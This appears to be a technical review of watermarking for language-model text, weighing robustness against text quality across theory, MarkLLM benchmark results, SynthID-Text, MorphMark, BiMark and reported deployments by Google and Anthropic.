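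The survey's first version addressed the conflict between robustness and quality in a remark about perplexity, noting that a stronger KGW watermark is easier to detect and more robust but lowers text quality. The fourth version added the argument about the limited number of good texts. The final version put the five trade-offs under separate headings and used that argument to explain why code and tables, with their strict formats, are hard to watermark. It also dropped a discussion of public trust and providers' reluctance to use watermarks, which was relevant to the trade-offs because providers decide how much quality to give up.

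### Can extra computation avoid the cost?

Liu and colleagues cite WaterMax (Giboulot and Furon, 2024) as an example of spending more time on generation. WaterMax leaves the model's logits and sampling unchanged. The model writes several drafts of each stretch of text, and WaterMax keeps the one in which the detector finds the strongest signal. Every draft is ordinary model output, so the watermark doesn't force in unlikely words.

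WaterMax takes considerable extra time. Suppose it uses KGW's colours and keeps the best of eight drafts for every ten tokens. If all tokens are equally likely, about 72 percent of the final text will be green, almost as much as with δ = 1, but the model has to write eight times as much text. For any one key, the divergence is also about the same as with δ = 1, roughly 0.1 nats per token. WaterMax has an advantage over KGW when some words are likelier than others, because its output, averaged over keys, then stays close to the model's distribution.

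The survey's example of a method that takes extra time in detection is that of Kuditipudi and colleagues, whose alignment search makes the watermark more robust without making it stronger. But Liu and colleagues also say that a practical watermark should add no burden in time or memory. By that standard, both methods only replace a loss of text quality with a computational burden.

### Are distortion-free marks harmless?

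Distortion-free watermarks may not avoid the conflict between robustness and text quality, because they preserve the model's output distribution only on average over secret keys, and a provider may use only one. If a model is asked to toss a coin, for example, Aaronson's rule makes it answer heads under half of all keys, but with any one key it always gives the same answer.

The same distinction applies to KGW in the first example. Each token is green under half of all keys, so the output averaged over keys matches the model's own distribution exactly. The divergence of 0.33 nats appears only when the key is fixed.

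Liu and colleagues cite evidence that such watermarks stop being unbiased over many outputs and warn of a possible loss of diversity. They also question whether these methods work with beam search, which some systems use to generate code. Beam search keeps the most likely continuations instead of drawing tokens at random, so the key has no random draw to replace.

Later work supports the concern about diversity. Gloaguen and colleagues proved that if a designer limits only the distortion averaged over keys, the most detectable watermark makes the model always give the same answer to the same prompt. Limiting the distortion for each key separately preserves more variety but tends to reduce quality more. The mark built from ten word choices has the same flaw, because its key determines one text and the model would write that text every time.

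### What theory says about the best balance

Most recent theory concerns the trade-off between detection and distortion in unedited text. *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) derives the best trade-off for a single token, assuming the least favourable probabilities that still leave the model a minimum amount of choice. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) extends this approach to practical watermarks for low-entropy text. It shows that when each token can score only 0 or 1, the best design is equivalent to an error-correcting code whose codewords differ in as many places as possible. Neither result shows how much text quality a watermark must lose to survive a given amount of editing.

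*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) comes closer to answering that question. It proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that a watermark can survive edits to a constant fraction of a text and still be undetectable without the key. Undetectable means that no efficient test can distinguish marked from unmarked output, even over many answers, so the watermark can't harm the text in any way that such a test could detect. This guarantee is stronger than being distortion-free, and it shows that robustness to a limited number of edits need not reduce text quality.

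However, the result requires a minimum entropy per token, and the fraction of edits it allows shrinks with roughly the seventh power of that minimum, so halving the minimum reduces the fraction to about 1/128. The bound on detection time also rises steeply as entropy falls, so the theorem is far from practical use. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) establishes the theoretical limit for watermarks built on such codes. If the text is a string of bits, they can withstand changes to just under half of the bits.

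These guarantees assume a limit on editing. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2024), which the survey does not cite, proves that an attacker can remove any watermark without much loss of quality if the attacker can judge the quality of an answer and make random changes that often preserve that quality and eventually lead to any other good answer. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) describes this result as a proven ceiling on robustness. The result applies even to strong watermarks, so a provider cannot stop such an attacker by accepting worse text in return for a stronger watermark.

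## What have measurements of robustness and quality shown?

Theory does not settle how much a robust watermark reduces text quality in practice. In May 2024, seven of the survey's ten authors and five other researchers released MarkLLM, an open-source toolkit that runs different watermarks under the same conditions. This addresses the main weakness of the survey's summary tables, which collect conclusions from studies that used different models and standards.

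### What MarkLLM tests

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MARKLLM*, used the toolkit to compare nine methods. Seven of them change the logits:

- KGW is the survey's reference method.
- Unigram is Zhao's single green list.
- SWEET marks only tokens with high entropy.
- EWD generates text as KGW does, but its detector gives high-entropy tokens more weight.
- SIR lets the meaning of the preceding text, rather than its exact words, decide which tokens to favour.
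- X-SIR adapts SIR to survive translation.
- UPV has a detector meant for public use.

The other two change the sampling. EXP is Aaronson's rule, and EXP-Edit is the method of Kuditipudi and colleagues.

MarkLLM can colour each token green or red, or shade it by how well it fits the key's random numbers, to show users where the signal lies. Of its twelve evaluation tools, two calculate detection rates, five attack the text and five measure its quality. The code repository, *MarkLLM*, listed eleven more methods by September 2025, including SynthID-Text, SemStamp and Hu and colleagues' unbiased watermark. Contributors have also added attacks, including one designed to steal a watermark's rule.

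For the main tests, Pan and colleagues gave Llama-7b, an early open-weight model, the first 30 tokens of texts from a web collection and had it write 200 more. They tested each detector on 200 marked texts and 200 of the original web texts, which were unmarked. They used two other models for translation and programming. The table shows the main results, and its headings give the scores for unmarked text. The false positive rates are calculated from the published figures.

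| Method | F1, unedited | F1, paraphrased by GPT-3.5 | False positive rate in the paraphrase test | Perplexity (8.2) | Translation, BLEU (31.8) | Programs that pass, % (43) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 1.000 | 0.803 | 24% | 13.6 | 28.2 | 34 |
| Unigram | 1.000 | 0.932 | 3% | 13.7 | 26.1 | 32 |
| SWEET | 1.000 | 0.813 | 23% | 13.7 | 28.2 | 37 |
| EWD | 0.997 | 0.825 | 21% | 13.4 | 28.2 | 34 |
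| UPV | 0.995 | 0.827 | 18% | 10.6 | 28.3 | 37 |
| SIR | 0.992 | 0.923 | 4% | 13.9 | 28.8 | 37 |
| X-SIR | 0.970 | 0.891 | 9% | 12.9 | 28.2 | 36 |
| EXP | 1.000 | 0.772 | 21% | 19.6 | – | 20 |
| EXP-Edit | 0.990 | 0.886 | 10% | 21.6 | – | 14 |

### Robustness in the toolkit's tests

Eight of the nine methods reached an F1 score of at least 0.99 on unedited text. Deleting words (30 percent of them in the toolkit's sample code) made little difference, and no method fell below 0.957. Replacing words with synonyms lowered scores more, but every method still scored at least 0.896.

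Paraphrasing separated the methods more clearly. KGW's score of 0.803 may look respectable, but a detector that flagged every text would score 0.667. Pan and colleagues also reset the threshold for each attack to the value that gave the best F1 score, which can hide a high false positive rate. With equal numbers of marked and unmarked texts,

F1 = 2 × TPR / (TPR + FPR + 1)

where TPR is the share of marked texts that the detector finds and FPR is the false positive rate. For KGW, TPR was 0.835, so FPR must have been 2 × 0.835 / 0.803 − 0.835 − 1, or about 0.24. The detector found most of the paraphrased texts only because it also flagged about a quarter of the human ones. Unigram's detector found 90 percent of the paraphrased texts while flagging only about 3 percent of the human ones.

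A school or newspaper couldn't use a detector that wrongly flags a quarter of human texts. At the 1 percent false positive rate that Wu and colleagues used, KGW's watermark hardly ever survived paraphrasing, while Zhao's single green list often did. The two studies agree on which method is more robust, but Wu and colleagues' figures are more relevant to practical use.

By the same calculation, the toolkit's published scores for UPV imply a false positive rate of 1 percent when the attack deletes words and 18 percent when GPT-3.5 paraphrases the text. UPV's detector has no adjustable threshold, so the rate should stay the same if the unmarked texts do. Either the unmarked texts or the detector differed between the tests, or the table contains an error.

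Pan and colleagues don't describe setting the nine methods to equal strength. Five of the nine (Unigram, UPV, EWD, SIR and X-SIR) share at least one author with the toolkit. These five include the two that did best after GPT-3.5 paraphrased the text. Anyone can rerun the open code, and Wu and colleagues' results support Unigram's advantage over KGW. The evidence for SIR's advantage comes more from the toolkit's own tests.

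### Quality in the toolkit's tests

Every method raised the perplexity of the text and reduced the number of working programs produced. All seven methods tested on translation also lowered the BLEU score. GPT-4 preferred the watermarked translation to the unmarked one in only 30 to 33 percent of cases, depending on the method.

Unigram fits the survey's account of the trade-off between robustness and quality. It withstands paraphrasing much better than KGW, but its translations score two BLEU points lower and its text is less diverse. SIR fits that account less well, because it is far more robust to paraphrasing than KGW, with similar perplexity and slightly better results in translation and programming. Strengthening a given watermark may well harm text more, but a different design can be more robust at a similar quality. However, SIR needs an additional model to interpret the preceding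 text, which requires more computation.

But SIR's advantage in quality may be due to chance. Pan and colleagues tested only 100 programs per method, so SIR's lead over KGW is three programs. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is almost seven programs. Even KGW's drop from 43 to 34 could be due to chance.

EWD should produce the same text as KGW, but its perplexity was 0.15 lower and its diversity score 0.23 higher, which is another sign of noise in the measurements. Differences of that size between other methods therefore mean little. SWEET should leave some tokens unmarked, yet its BLEU score matches KGW's to three decimal places, so the translation test may not have distinguished between the two.

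The perplexity baseline of 8.2 is also uncertain. It may come from human writing, because the toolkit's sample code compares marked text with "natural" text. In that case, part of the rise to 13.6 would reflect the difference between human writing and Llama's, not the watermark. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MorphMark*, used the model's own unmarked output as the baseline and found that KGW with δ = 1.25 raised perplexity from 10.5 to 11.5 on OPT-1.3B. That rise is much smaller, although the models and perhaps the watermark strengths also differ.

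The results for EXP are the least convincing. Averaged over keys, its rule preserves the model's probabilities, so a perplexity of 19.6 is surprising. The repository's log shows that contributors added a top-k filter, which restricts the model to the k most likely tokens, for EXP and related methods only in July 2024. If the other methods had such a filter in these tests and EXP didn't, only EXP could have chosen very unlikely words.

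Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *BiMark*, found no such harm when they tested an equivalent form of the rule on translation. It scored 22.1 BLEU, compared with 21.9 without a watermark. The same experiment gives clearer evidence of a trade-off within KGW. With δ at 1, 1.5 and 2, BLEU fell to 21.4, 20.7 and 19.6, and summaries also became steadily worse. Runs varied by at most about a quarter of a BLEU point, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

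### SynthID-Text

Most academic tests use a few hundred texts from small models, but Google DeepMind had access to a much larger sample. In 2024, Sumanth Dathathri, Pushmeet Kohli and colleagues published SynthID-Text, a sampling watermark, in *Nature*. According to Scimex's *Can we 'watermark' AI-generated text so we know where it came from?*, quality and computing efficiency requirements had until then prevented large-scale use of text watermarks.

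SynthID-Text chooses each token through a tournament. It samples candidates from the model's probabilities and uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to assign a bit, 0 or 1, to every token in the vocabulary. Candidates compete in pairs, where a 1 beats a 0 and ties are broken at random. The winners advance to the next round, which uses a new set of bits. A tournament usually has thirty rounds, which would require over a billion candidates, so the program calculates the resulting probabilities directly instead of sampling the candidates. The detector reconstructs the bits and checks whether the text contains more 1s than chance would produce.

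In the earlier example of two tokens with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, one round raises the more likely token to 99 percent if only its bit is 1, lowers it to 81 percent if only the other token's bit is 1, and leaves it at 90 percent if the bits are equal. The average is exactly 90 percent, whereas KGW with δ = 2 lowered it to 77 percent. In the method's "distortionary" mode, more than two candidates meet at once, which strengthens the signal but changes the average.

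Google tested the non-distortionary mode in live conversations with Gemini. Across about 20 million responses, users' ratings showed no sign that the watermark reduced quality, according to Nature Asia. This is the strongest evidence that a watermark can preserve the quality of individual answers in a real product. But users rate one answer at a time, so the test could easily miss a loss of variety between answers.

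In Wu and colleagues' comparison, SynthID left perplexity almost unchanged, but the detector missed most watermarked texts after light word replacement or paraphrasing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a watermark can both preserve text quality and withstand editing.

### Newer methods that promise a better balance

MorphMark, from 2025, adjusts its strength at every token. If green tokens have little probability to begin with, favouring them can force in a poor word. MorphMark therefore leaves the probabilities practically unchanged when green tokens have a combined probability of 15 percent or less. Above that, it transfers a share r of the red tokens' probability to the green ones. In its most successful version,

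r = exp(1.3P) − 1

where P is the green tokens' original probability and r cannot exceed 1.

If P is 20 percent, MorphMark raises it to 44 percent and KGW with δ = 1.25 raises it to 47 percent. If P is 50 percent, MorphMark raises it to 96 percent and KGW to 78 percent. Once P exceeds about 53 percent, MorphMark in effect bans red tokens.

Wang and colleagues tested it on 400 prompts with three OPT models and replaced 30 percent of the words with synonyms. The results below are for the smallest and largest models at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

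| Model | Method | Detected after replacement | Perplexity | Perplexity of unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | KGW, δ = 1.25 | 80.5% | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| OPT-1.3B | MorphMark | 96.0% | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| OPT-6.7B | KGW, δ = 1.25 | 81.5% | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| OPT-6.7B | MorphMark | 91.0% | 9.7 | 9.0 |

Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of both methods, and MorphMark had the better balance across the range. This is more persuasive than a comparison at a single setting. Strengthening MorphMark still worsened perplexity, so it reduces the trade-off without eliminating it.

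Perplexity may overstate MorphMark's quality. When the most likely word is green, banning the red alternatives lowers perplexity by making the text more predictable, but it also leaves the model fewer choices. Tests of perplexity, translation, summarisation and code wouldn't necessarily reveal this loss of variety. Hu and colleagues' unbiased method also had a perplexity of 11.6 on OPT-1.3B, when it should have stayed near the unmarked 10.5. Something other than the watermarks may therefore have affected the comparison, and the gap between MorphMark and KGW on that model is only about 0.1.

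On a programming test, StarCoder2-3B solved 25.0 percent of the problems without a watermark, 23.8 percent with MorphMark and 20.7 percent with EWD. The test has 164 problems, so the model solved five more with MorphMark than with EWD. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MorphMark becomes nearly ineffective when entropy is extremely low.

BiMark, also from 2025, is designed to carry a message without reducing quality. It splits the vocabulary into halves and raises the probability of one half, chosen by a bit derived from the key, the preceding tokens and the message. Each half is equally likely to be chosen, so each token's average probability over keys stays the same. BiMark repeats this with ten different splits, so each generated token provides ten votes on one bit of the message.

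Feng and colleagues compared BiMark with MPAC, a KGW-based method, on Llama3-8B. When 50 tokens carried an eight-bit message, BiMark recovered 95 percent of the bits, and MPAC recovered 79 percent at the stronger of its two settings. If errors are independent, about two thirds of BiMark's messages would be completely correct. In 100-token texts with 30 percent of the words replaced by synonyms, BiMark recovered 70 percent of the bits and MPAC 58 percent, while guessing would recover half.

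BiMark matched unmarked text in translation and summarisation, but its perplexity on longer texts is puzzling. It fell from 8.5 at 50 tokens to 4.6 at 300, while MPAC's fell only from 9.8 to 8.4. An unbiased watermark shouldn't make text so much more predictable than MPAC does. Repetition is one possible cause. The comparison doesn't include perplexity for unmarked text of the same length, which would help explain the drop.

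### Watermarks in use

Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). Keverenge (2026) reports in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* that Anthropic's Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026 mark their text worldwide, and that older models are to follow. The change accompanied Anthropic's decision to sign a code of practice under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI uses SynthID for images, according to Simons's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026).

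Anthropic told users that its watermark has no practical effect on the content or quality of Claude's answers. Claude's watermark derives from SynthID-Text, so Google's experiment makes this plausible. But Anthropic has not published its exact settings, so tests of the public SynthID code give only a rough idea of how Claude's watermark performs.

Bergmann (2026) suggests in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* that the strength of the watermark signal may indicate how much Claude contributed to a text. That inference is risky because short length, predictable wording or later editing can also weaken the signal.

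Phan and colleagues point out that most robustness tests apply one change at a time, while real text may be summarised, translated and rewritten in turn. They also explain why a provider might prefer a mild watermark to a robust one. The provider bears the loss of quality and the extra computing, other organisations receive much of the benefit, and dissatisfied users can switch to a competitor that doesn't mark its text.
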